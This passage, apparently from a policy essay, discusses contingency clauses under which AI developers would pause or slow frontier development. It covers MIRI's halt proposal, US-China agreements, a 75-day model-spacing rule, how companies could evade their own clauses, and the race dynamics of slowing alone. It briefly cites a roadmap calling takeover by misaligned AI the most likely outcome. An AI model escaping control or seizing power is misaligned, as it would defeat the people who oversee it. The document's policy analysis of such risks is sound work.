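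The roadmap also covers when the company should pause at a different point. It might pause earlier if it could not control AI that capable. If rivals progressed mainly by stealing its models, it would lose almost nothing by slowing down early. These contingencies are more useful than most of the developers' own clauses. But the plan requires a responsible company to be in the lead and relies heavily on bootstrapping. The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as "arguably the most likely outcome".

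MIRI's essay responding to OpenAI argues that developers should stop racing to build superintelligence. It points out that nobody knows how capable AI must be to solve alignment, or how capable it must be to cause a global catastrophe. If AI becomes dangerous before it can help with alignment, no trigger can be late enough to get that help and early enough to avoid the danger.

Under the specimen clauses, a developer continues until it reaches a signpost that requires it to stop. The MIRI proposal reverses this default by requiring the developer to stop until it has shown that it is safe to continue. The main advantage of a halt is that it protects people even if warning signs never appear. The drawback is that society would have to wait for the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for a long time and perhaps unnecessarily.

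A halt by one company would not stop the others, so the plan depends on an agreement that governments can enforce. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a milder version, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the "linchpin" of that scenario. Technical evidence alone could not trigger such a fallback, because both governments would have to accept it.

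A company could still use the same default on a smaller scale. Its permission to train a model could expire every 30 days unless the risk owner renewed it based on new evidence. Training would then stop if staff failed to run a test or if nobody wanted to sign the renewal.

### Whether a company would keep to its own clause

A company could get around the 75-day rule without openly breaking it, by calling a new model an update to the old one or by making an optimistic forecast. The clause should count any system that is more capable than its predecessor by a set amount, including systems that only staff use. An outside evaluator could keep the forecasts and compare them with what happened. If the company often predicted 80 days and took 60, the evaluator would have good reason to raise the threshold.

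A company can also rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Requiring 90 days' notice before any clause is loosened would make this harder during a crisis, while changes that tightened a clause could take effect immediately. Even so, a company determined to continue could ignore a voluntary rule. Regulations from 1992 require British offshore energy companies to produce safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI has no comparably established standards.

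A contingency plan can also be too rigid. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety-case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case has to change with the system. Detailed plans go stale, so a contingency clause should specify only the first steps, such as who pauses which work and how soon, and leave the rest until people understand the new situation.

The clause also needs frequent review. *AI risk agility plans v0 1*, a proposal for government planning, recommends a regular review that officials can speed up when necessary, and some thought in advance about when that would be. Developers could review their clauses after each new model instead of once a year. In the worked example, seven models would arrive before the first annual review if nobody slowed down.

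The disadvantage to a developer that slows down alone is harder to avoid. Suppose the company leaves 75 days between models while a rival follows the original, accelerating schedule. A rival that starts two months behind, the low end of Greenblatt's range for Plan C, will overtake the company after about a year, and one that starts nine months behind will do so after about 22 months. The company can therefore slow down early for a while without being overtaken, but it has to use that time to make its safeguards faster or to get its rivals to slow down as well.

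If neither works, the company can speed up again or let its rival pass. Greenblatt and Larsen take letting the rival pass seriously. A company that stopped making its AI more capable could put all its resources into safety research and give the results to whoever was ahead. Its sacrifice would also show governments that it was serious about the danger. The rival might not use the research, but Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this is a convenient argument for a company that wants to stay in the lead.
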